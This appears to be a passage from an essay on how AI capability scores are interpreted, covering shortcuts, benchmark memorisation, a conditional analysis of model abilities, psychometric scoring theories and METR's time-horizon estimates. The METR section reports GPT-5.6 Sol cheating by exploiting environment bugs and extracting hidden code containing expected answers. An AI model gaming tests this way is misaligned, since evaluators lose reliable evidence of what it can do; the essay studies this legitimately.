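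Few prompts give the model the answer outright, but some give it the method. If a tester explains how to carry in addition and the model then gets every sum right, it has followed a method the tester supplied. Barnes suggests a useful standard when she discusses how to tell that a model is not doing its best. She looks for better prompts that give no extra information about the task, meaning that they would not help a human do better. An explanation of carrying would help a child who has yet to learn it but not an accountant, so the tester has to decide which human to compare the model with. The standard also assumes that people and models need to be told the same things.

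A tester can sometimes tell how much of a score is due to the help a model received by trying the same help on a new task. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score seems to have come from what the harness's designers knew about that game. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with their harness, against a published 30.16%. Before crediting Opus 5 with the higher figure, which is the vendor's own, one would want to see the result on games that the designers had never seen.

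Even when the facts are clear, it may be impossible to divide credit for a score between a model and its tools. Suppose the model that drops the carry, and so gets 55% of sums right, is given word problems about apples, spread evenly over all 8,100 pairs, and always picks out the right numbers. With a calculator, it answers every problem correctly. Without the calculator it would score 55%, and the calculator without the model would score nothing, because it can't read. Removing the calculator lowers the score by 45 points and removing the model lowers it by 100, so crediting each with the drop would give 145 points of credit for a score of 100. For the same reason, the 37.2 points between Astra's two scores measure what the adapter adds under those conditions, not its share of the 99.9%.

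A tester can be more informative by saying which part of the system carries out each step. In the apple problems, the model reads the question and chooses the operation, and the calculator works out the sum. This supports the claim that the model can turn such problems into sums and solve them with a calculator, but not the claim that it can add. To divide credit this way, the tester needs a theory of what steps the task involves and which part of the system performs each one.

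The record of calls to a calculator provides most of what such a theory needs. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox to run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for one of the games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no code interpreter. But since Astra wrote the maze solver, the solver's success is also evidence that Astra can program a solution, and anyone can read the code to check. Outside testers can't check the Provider Adapter this way while the reasoning it retains is hidden from them.

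## When a success counts as evidence of a capability

A model may give right answers without being able to do the task, even if it gets no help from a tester or a tool. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who build and test models count a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. They object that a model can meet this standard while doing something else that happens to produce the same answers.

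Requiring a model to succeed reliably rules out plain luck. A program that picks every token at random, which Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM, may get one sum right but won't get sums right reliably. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. For example, a developer may worry if a model produces hate speech even once.

Other coincidental successes continue when the test is repeated. In Harding and Sharadin's main example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases with their labels before and remember which are forgeries. Or he may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn. In either case, he could do badly with another collection. Similarly, a model that a user has told to output 57 whatever the question will always get 23 + 34 right, but will get most other sums wrong. In real evaluations,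 this problem usually comes from shortcuts, like Kevin's sorting by wear, or from memorised test questions.

### A shortcut in BERT

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that BERT, one of the best language models of its day, used a shortcut to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". After training on MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs, BERT got 84% of MNLI's test questions right.

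McCoy and his co-authors suspected that a model could do this well while largely ignoring grammar. MNLI's training set contained 2,158 pairs in which the first sentence included every word of the second and entailed it, but only 261 in which it included every word without entailing it. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever a pair has this overlap. The researchers also considered two narrower rules, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it.

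To find out whether BERT followed such rules, they used templates to write 30,000 new pairs, called HANS. In half of them the rules give the right answer. In the other half they give the wrong one, as with "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". BERT's accuracy was as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
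|---|---|---|
| All words overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

The average over all six groups is about 55%. Judged by that average alone, BERT would have seemed to be guessing, but it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

The overlap rules probably didn't cause the mistakes that people recruited online made on the new pairs, because they did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%). The pairs may have been hard for them, though, since they got only 76% of a sample right, compared with 97% for three linguists.

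When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to BERT's training set, its score on HANS rose to almost 100%. They then left some sentence types out of the added examples and tested BERT on those. It got 84% right on one omitted type but 0% on another, passive sentences that entail the second sentence. The training set still contained many passive sentences that don't entail the second sentence, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another. BERT is long out of date and its scores aren't evidence about current models, but testers still build cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

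### Memorised tests in 2026

Memorisation is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models by giving each one some solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It also reproduced a typing error. Counting only exact matches of both question and answer, ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9%, respectively.

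This is very strong evidence that the test questions were in ERNIE's training data, but it doesn't show that ERNIE could not have solved them otherwise. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This scoring is deliberately harsh. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17%, but the highest possible score under this method is only 20%. ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions that weren't counted as leaked. It may have memorised some of those too, since the count missed anything that ERNIE had memorised but did not write out exactly. Still, 17% is probably a poor estimate of how well it solves such problems.

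The same calculation is much less informative for HumanEval, because only six of the 164 problems remain. ERNIE solved all six, but a model that solves 61% of such problems would also solve all six about one time in twenty.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested models as programming agents. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at 89 familiar tasks and 68.0% of attempts at versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which would explain part of each drop, and both models still succeeded in most attempts at the changed tasks.

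An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper partly replicated, provides more direct evidence. They found that Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated rules from a benchmark's hidden grading tests as if they were part of the instructions. A skilled programmer might guess some of these rules. But when the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi kept to the old rule, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess about the edited task.

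Tests for memorisation can mislead. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a test in which a model has to fill in a missing part of a question that it could not work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly written problems than on existing benchmarks, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the benchmark questions. However, the researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new problems also helped the models to guess, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has memorised the question.

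### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin try to exclude all these coincidences with one added condition. They first fix an operationalisation of the task. A model M can then do task T if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across the test questions:

*If the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at T, then M succeeds at T.*

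The proposal, called the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, adapts an old account of human ability, on which people can do what they would do if they tried. Saying that a model "tries" to do T is shorthand for saying that its output is directed at T, and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

An output can be directed at a task and still be wrong, as when a model tries to add 27 and 38 and gets 55. It can also be right without being directed at the task, as when the model only repeats a number from the prompt that happens to be the answer. Such a success isn't evidence that the model can add. Similarly, if a base model responds to an addition problem with another addition problem, this failure isn't evidence that it can't add.

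The analysis needs some way to tell whether an explanation is good. Harding and Sharadin judge an explanation by what it predicts would have happened if the input had been different. This leads to a behavioural test with two parts. An output is directed at T if:

- it changes when the tester changes the input in ways that are relevant to T, and
- it stays the same when the tester changes the input in ways that are irrelevant to T.

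For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant one. The table applies both changes to five imaginary models that all answered "57" to the original question:

| How the model got "57" | Reply when 23 becomes 24 | Reply when the question is reworded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds | 58 | 57 | Passes |
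| It repeats a number that the user told it to output | 57 | 57 | Fails the first part |
| It picks a random number from 50 to 60, as the user asked | Varies | Varies | Fails the second part |
| It recites an answer memorised with the exact wording | Something else | Something else | Fails the second part |
| It adds but drops the carry | 58 | 57 | Passes |

The test is only meant to pick out attempts at addition, whether or not they succeed, so the last model can pass it and still not count as able to add. That model would get only 55% of all two-digit sums right.

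If a model passes only by changing its answer, it is safer to use only changes to the question that alter the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, for example, leaves the right answer at 57, so a model that adds correctly would wrongly fail. Changes that leave the right answer the same can also be informative. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions earlier findings that some models good at standard addition gave different answers to A + B and B + A, which a model that adds properly would not do.

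A tester can also change things other than the question. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put test questions into the training data of small models and found that sampling temperature and solution length helped separate memorisation from generalisation. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so this may not work as well for much larger commercial models.

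### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their analysis into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation of the task and generate many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its outputs.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance. Discard the outputs that fail.
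5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the questions that remain, conclude that it can do the task. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

Here is an invented example. A tester puts 100 sums to a model under one set of conditions, with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the behavioural test | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Fails the behavioural test | 5 | 35 | 40 |
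| All outputs | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The raw accuracy is 62%, but 57 of the 60 outputs that pass the test are right, so the conditional rate is 95%. The tester discards the other 40 outputs. The 35 wrong ones might be refusals or further questions, and the five right ones might be numbers the model would have given whatever the sum was.

If the tester had to discard many more outputs, the same conditional rate would be weaker evidence. It would be estimated from fewer outputs and, more importantly, the discarded questions might be ones the model would have done badly on. In the example, if the model had attempted all 100 sums, it could have got anywhere from none to all of the other 40 right, for a total between 57% and 97%. If only 20 outputs had passed and 19 of them were right, the conditional rate would still be 95%, but the total could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

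To narrow this range, the tester has to assume that the discarded questions resemble the others, which they may not. For example, 45% of two-digit sums require a carry from the units, and if the model had avoided most of these, its success on the rest would be weak evidence that it can carry. Harding and Sharadin accordingly advise caution when a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of questions.

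They also want the tester to choose the test for step 4 in advance. Otherwise, the tester could look at the wrong answers, decide that none of them was a real attempt, and get a conditional rate of 100% for almost any model.

### Attempts and successes

The conditional analysis makes the distinction between competence and performance easier to apply to models, because it separates two things that a score combines:

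P(right) = P(attempt) × P(right | attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(right | no attempt)

In the invented example, this is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.62. The second factor, P(right | attempt), reflects a model's competence when it is measured under the conditions that suit the model best. A model may have a low overall score only because it makes few attempts.

Harding and Sharadin use this to explain why different methods raise or lower a score. In their view, worked examples in the prompt mostly clarify which task to attempt, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces attempts and leaves the capability in place. They point out that special prompts and a little further training can undo the refusals. Worked examples may also teach the model a method, so the division is not always neat.

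*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested models on addition and measured whether they attempted the sum separately from whether they got it right. Each prompt asked the model to perform a calculation and gave it a code in which words stood for digits and symbols. In one case, "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4, "France" meant +, and so on. The sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". A model that replied "Paris" had answered the question instead of doing the sum. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognised that there was a sum to do. The two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek r1, sometimes answered the question or got confused.

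De Leeuw and colleagues take their results as evidence against attributing reasoning abilities to language models. On the conditional analysis, though, the reply "Paris" is evidence that o1 could lose track of an explicit instruction. It is not evidence about whether o1 can add, because it is not an attempt at the sum. All four models are now old, but separating these two kinds of failure is just as useful for new ones.

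A model may also readily do something on request that it rarely does otherwise. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced content that breaks ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural events, in 80% to 87% of trials when researchers explicitly asked for it. The study contrasts this with what the models wrote in ordinary stories and problem-solving. It describes the explicit requests as an exploratory addition, with only 30 trials per model, and as limited as a general measure of capability.

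### Where the theory comes in

To use the behavioural test, someone first has to decide which changes to a task are relevant. Writing the digits of a sum as words, for example, leaves the sum unchanged but adds a decoding step. If a model adds normally in ordinary notation but fails with number words, one tester may conclude that it can't add and another that it can't decode. To decide which conclusion is right, they need some idea of how the model gets from the text to the answer.

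Harding and Sharadin reduce this difficulty by considering only inputs that the model could receive where people will use it. If all its users write in English, a tester shouldn't translate the question into Finnish. This restriction makes the test more practical, but it also narrows the claim. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases Kevin had memorised, he would be able to detect forgeries there but not in general. Similarly, the word-overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs in MNLI's training set to which it applies, so BERT might have served well enough for sorting sentences of that kind.

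Someone also has to think of the rival explanations. BERT's 84% would have remained good evidence of a capability if nobody had suspected that the model relied on word overlap. McCoy and his co-authors suspected this because they had studied the training data and knew that neural networks tend to pick up statistical patterns. The HANS pairs would not have exposed a different shortcut that also worked on them.

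Even when the tester knows exactly what the model does, it may be unclear which explanation is best. The model that drops the carry can be described as trying to add and often failing, or as always succeeding at a different task, adding without carrying. The second description predicts all its outputs, including the wrong ones. If that makes it the better explanation, none of the outputs is an attempt at addition, and the tester should discard them all instead of reporting a success rate of 55%. The model does not count as able to add either way, but the two reports would lead a developer to expect different results from further training.

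Whether a success counts as evidence of a capability also depends on a theory of the task. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) treats the definition of a capability as a theoretical commitment that evaluators should state before testing. It holds that a benchmark is invalid if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it. A model that had memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums could pass any test of two-digit addition, so by this standard anyone who thinks adding requires calculation would have to reject all such tests. Harding and Sharadin are more permissive. They write that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries, using memory. The two positions disagree about what "can add" means, and more testing of the model would not settle that.

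Behaviour can show whether a model has learned to add or only memorised sums if there are too many sums to memorise, or if the developer has kept some out of training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The researcher can withhold many of the 12,769 possible pairs from training. A network that has learned the rule should get all the withheld pairs right, while one that has only memorised its training pairs has no stored answers for them. This test works because the researcher controls the training data, but people who test commercial models usually don't know which sums the models have seen.

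### Objections

The behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Genuine understanding of language and a fine sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. Harding and Sharadin accept this limit and suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs doesn't need to know which description is right. The more pressing difficulty is that testers can try only a limited number of changes, and two explanations that predict the same outputs for all of those may predict different outputs for changes nobody has tried.

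Checking the steps as well as the answer can help show whether a success is evidence of a capability. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues on puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule for transforming a grid. Models that produced the right grid often failed at the intermediate steps that should have led to it. This makes it less likely that they had applied the rule, although people also sometimes solve a puzzle without being able to reconstruct how.

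For some tasks, irrelevant changes are hard to find. If the task is to translate a sentence, almost any rewording may call for a different translation, so the tester can't apply the second part of the test. The tester can still reword the instruction around the sentence, but this does little to rule out a memorised translation. Memorised test questions pose a similar problem in general, because nobody knows exactly how much rewording makes a question new to the model. Harding and Sharadin offer the behavioural test as only one way to apply their analysis, and for such tasks they would again look for evidence inside the model.

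The last objection is that the conditional may be true of a model that seems to lack the capability. Suppose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that it can't produce hate speech. But it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis counts it as able. The same problem arises for a person who would dance well if they tried but is too nervous ever to try.

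Harding and Sharadin are not sure that the conditional is true in such a case, because they require so little for a model to count as "trying". If it is, they would borrow the amendment Mandelkern and colleagues made for people, and require that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success. They suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing it. The perfectly tuned model would then lack the ability, because it has no such action available. But in practice fine-tuning lowers these probabilities without reducing them to zero, so someone has to decide how low the probability must be for an action to count as unavailable. An output that appears once in a million replies may be practically unavailable to a single user, but a company that serves millions of people can expect it every day.

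## How a test score becomes a capability estimate

Suppose a tester has decided what counts as part of the model, how much help to allow and which answers to accept, and the model then gets 55 of 100 two-digit sums right. "The model adds with 55% reliability" is a fair description if the model has a 55% chance of getting any given sum right. But a model that drops the carry would also score about 55, by getting every sum without a carry right and every other sum wrong.

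In *Position*, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue that a score is evidence of capability only if we assume a theory of how ability produces answers. Evaluators who report an average have already assumed one. Jo and Wilson take their examples from psychometrics, the study of measuring mental abilities, where statisticians have long used exam answers to estimate abilities they can't observe directly.

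### Theories of how ability produces answers

*Classical test theory*, which dates from the early twentieth century, is the simplest:

φ = θ + ε, with E[ε] = 0 and Cov(θ, ε) = 0

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is an error. The two conditions mean that errors average to zero and are unrelated to ability. If both hold, the average over many questions approaches the true score, so a tester can just count right answers. Nearly all AI benchmarks work this way, which treats every question as equally informative.

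An average also depends on how hard the questions were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50%, but both may be poor if the questions were trivial.

*Item response theory* (IRT) separates the ability of the test-taker from the features of the questions. In its common two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer to question i is:

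P(right) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is now the ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is its *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is higher, so is its chance, and the difference is greater for questions with high discrimination.

IRT also assumes *local independence*, which means that for a test-taker of known ability, success on one question gives no further information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this assumption can fail even for a language model with no memory of earlier questions, because two questions may both depend on some factor other than the ability in the formula. For example, even if we know how well a model adds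 overall, its failure on 27 + 38 makes failure on 46 + 27 more likely, since both sums need a carry.

*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single ability with a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks. For two-digit addition, the list might be adding single digits and carrying. The tester specifies which skills each question requires, and the chance of a right answer is:

- 1 − sᵢ if the model has all the required skills, where sᵢ is the probability of a *slip*
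- gᵢ if it lacks any of them, where gᵢ is the probability of a successful *guess*, which includes success through a shortcut.

This version is called DINA. Another version, DINO, requires only one of the listed skills, so it suits tasks a model can do in several ways, such as recalling a sum or calculating it.

The estimate can depend heavily on the guess probability. Suppose a tester knows that a model can add single digits and thinks it equally likely that it can or can't carry. The model then answers three sums that require carrying, and gets two right and one wrong. With a slip probability of 10% and a guess probability of 20%, these answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the model can carry and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it can't. The tester should therefore be 72% confident that it can. But a tester who suspects that the model has memorised many sums might set the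 guess probability at 40%. The second figure then rises to 0.096, and the same answers should leave the tester only 46% confident that the model can carry.

Jo and Wilson also describe *Bayesian network skill models*, in which some skills depend on others. If carrying depends on adding single digits, a failure on 3 + 4 lowers the estimates for both skills.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models answer four questions, all with difficulty 0. The first two questions have discrimination 2 and the last two have discrimination 0.5. Model A gets only the first two right, and model B only the last two. Both score 50%, so classical test theory gives them the same estimate.

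With IRT, the tester looks for the ability that makes the actual answers most likely. For model A, the likelihood is:

L(θ) = σ(2θ)² × (1 − σ(0.5θ))²

The likelihood of model A's answers is highest where 4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ) = 4, which gives an ability θ of about +0.86. For model B, the right-hand side is 1 and the estimate is about −0.86. Under this theory, a weak model will probably fail the first two questions, while even a fairly strong one will often miss the others, so model A's successes are good evidence of ability and its failures are only weak evidence against it. If all four questions had the same discrimination, only the number of right answers would matter and both estimates would be 0.

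The two theories also lead to different predictions for four new questions with the same features. The IRT estimates imply an average score of 73% for model A and 27% for model B, while classical test theory implies 50% for each. A tester can test which prediction is better by asking more questions. If model A keeps scoring 50%, the discriminations may be wrong for this model, or the last two questions may measure a different ability. Four answers are far too few to settle this, since each IRT estimate has a standard error of about 0.93.

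The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of abilities and the choice of scale. In their own analysis, Jo and Wilson assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which would shrink the estimates in this example to about ±0.5. The scale is a convention, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves every predicted probability the same. An ability of 0.86 therefore has meaning only relative to the chosen scale.

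Testers usually estimate the discriminations from the answers of many other models, so model A's estimate depends on which models those were. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ability estimate does not automatically carry over between groups of test-takers. For example, if most of the other models had memorised the last two questions, those questions would show little about those models but might show a good deal about a new model that had not memorised them. This method also requires no hypothesis about what causes a model to succeed, which some critics see as its main weakness.

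Discriminations vary in real benchmarks. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted the two-parameter model to seven sets of questions, six of them from a public leaderboard with 2,211 models. The more the discriminations varied within a set, the less the ranking by estimated ability agreed with the ranking by accuracy. On one mathematics benchmark, two of Alibaba's Qwen models ranked substantially higher by estimated ability than by accuracy. The researchers suggest that accuracy may underestimate these two models. This inference requires that a single ability explain the results, an assumption they list among their method's limitations.

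### The same answers under four theories

To show how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson analysed one set of answers in four ways. They tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme, recommending a film and spotting which of two sentences is sarcastic. They asked each question in 20 wordings.

Classical test theory and item response theory (IRT) mostly ranked the models in the same order, so someone who only wanted to know which model was best would usually have reached the same answer with either. IRT needed fewer questions, and it separated some models that accuracy could not. One model had the same accuracy on sarcasm as on a task about word categories, but IRT estimated its ability to be lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

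The estimates of particular skills were less stable. In Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnostic model, poor film recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. Their network model added a skill, world knowledge, which affected film recommendations, judgements about causes and social reasoning. A lack of world knowledge accounted for many of the errors in this model, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

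Jo and Wilson chose both skill structures as illustrations, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. A tester could investigate by adding the relevant facts about the films to the prompt. If the recommendations then improved a great deal, a lack of knowledge would be the better explanation. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed. They also recommend that evaluators check, where they can, whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

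### Errors that do not average out

All these theories treat the difference between what ability predicts and what a test-taker actually does as random. A pupil may misread one question and guess another correctly, and over a long exam such accidents roughly cancel out. Jo and Wilson think this is a reasonable assumption for people but that language models systematically violate it. A change of wording, temperature or system prompt can shift a model's results in a consistent direction. Their revised version of classical test theory includes these shifts:

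φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the wording of question i, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as temperature, g(c) is the shift due to context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ is the only term that is random noise.

Asking more questions doesn't remove a bias that all the questions share. Suppose a model gets 80% of sums right on average over all the ways in which people ask for them, but 90% when the question is "What is x + y?". If a tester uses only that wording, their estimate will approach 90% as the test gets longer. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, because each question usually has only one wording and the same people tend to write all the questions.

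In Jo and Wilson's experiment, accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. The direction of the difference also varied. On the rhyming task, for example, the original wording lowered one Llama model's score and raised one Qwen model's. On judgements about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wordings but lost to it with the rewordings. Jo and Wilson also briefly tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and generally found smaller differences. All these models are now old, so the sizes of the differences are a poor guide to current models.

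Even averaging over many wordings assumes that the shifts in score caused by wording cancel out over the wordings people naturally use, and that the tester's rewordings are a fair sample of those. Nobody has a complete list of natural wordings to sample from.

The psychometric theories also treat response time as a sign of how a person thinks, an assumption that is just as doubtful for most models. A chatbot may reply slowly only because its servers are busy. The number of reasoning tokens a model uses could be more informative, though it also depends on the prompt and the developer's settings.

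The contrast with people is less sharp than Jo and Wilson suggest, because people make systematic errors too. A child who has not learned to carry will get every sum that requires carrying wrong. But teachers have long experience of children's mistakes and can write questions to catch them, while testers have much less experience of language models' mistakes.

### Tests made for people

Many AI benchmarks include exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when such an exam can show that a model understands a concept. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless conceivable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

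They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of examples for which the following holds:

If f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who gets all the examples in S right has understood the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, so it could get all of S right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. If children's only mistake in addition were dropping the carry, 27 + 38 would be enough to test a child, but a model could answer "65" from memory and then fail on 46 + 27.

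The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. The overall results were:

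| Task after a correct definition | "Potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic method on a slightly different group of nine models. When a model answered a question from a standard exam correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. The average rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is chance, so the grade was not the expected one about 31% of the time. They regard this as a lower bound, since a model may also miss its own mistakes.

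These figures are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to how well these models would use a concept. It is less clear how much misunderstanding the figures show. The framework assumes that each model has one fixed interpretation of a concept, so any error after a correct definition counts as misunderstanding. But a model could understand a rhyme scheme and still make a mistake in a particular poem, which a cognitive diagnostic model would treat as a slip. To judge how much the models differed from people, we would want to know how often people who can define the same concepts make errors on the same tasks. The study did not measure this, although it gives examples of failures that the researchers think no person who understood the concept would make.

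Because a definition alone might be too easy a test, the researchers also simulated stricter ones, in which a model had to both define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed these tests performed only modestly better on later tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues show formally that an exam made for people is valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. They conclude that the exam is valid only under this condition, which is slightly too strong, because it could also be valid if models had strange misunderstandings that it happened to catch. For example, no child thinks that the answer to every sum is 57, but asking for 27 + 38 would expose a model that answered this way. The tester needs a reason to believe that the exam would catch any misunderstanding the model is likely to have.

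An exam may also be unfair to a new kind of test-taker. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a human intelligence test, partly because it can't read. In either case, showing that a test works well for people doesn't show that it measures the same thing in another kind of test-taker.

Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. They object to inferring from such a score that the model will do well at other tasks that require the same concepts.

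### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for scoring answers can change an estimate even more than the theory of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not the length of time for which a model can work independently, as METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the measure's limitations. In March, METR (2026) set out the formula that it fits to the results:

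P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one in IRT, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. By cheating, it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

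| How METR counted attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. By comparison, when METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its usual curve on Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates of the model's horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5.

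Counting cheating as failure will probably underestimate Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs where it cheated is closer to Harding and Sharadin's protocol, because copying the expected answer is not an attempt at the task. But this treats the remaining runs as representative, and Sol may have cheated most where it could not succeed otherwise. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success is appropriate if the claim is that Sol can get a passing mark by whatever means it finds. That may matter to someone worried about computer security, but a customer who needs working software will not accept it as evidence that Sol can write the software.

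The two higher figures are also far beyond the range of the test, which has no task longer than 30 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion is plausible, but it too relies on the background assumption that Sol did not depart sharply from the trend.

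### Benchmarks as engineering tools

Some model developers may think this asks too much of a benchmark. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are engineering tools for helping developers make progress quickly. Accuracy is easy to calculate and explain, and on this view it doesn't matter much what a benchmark measures as long as higher scores go with better products.

The two authors accept that this use of benchmarks is legitimate, but reply that developers still have to assume that some differences in the results matter and others are noise. This is true, but it doesn't show that developers need a theory of ability. A team comparing two versions of a model can check whether higher-scoring versions have pleased its users more in the past. If they have, the team needs to assume only that this pattern will continue. Even that assumption may fail if the next version has memorised the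 test, as ERNIE had memorised much of GSM8K.

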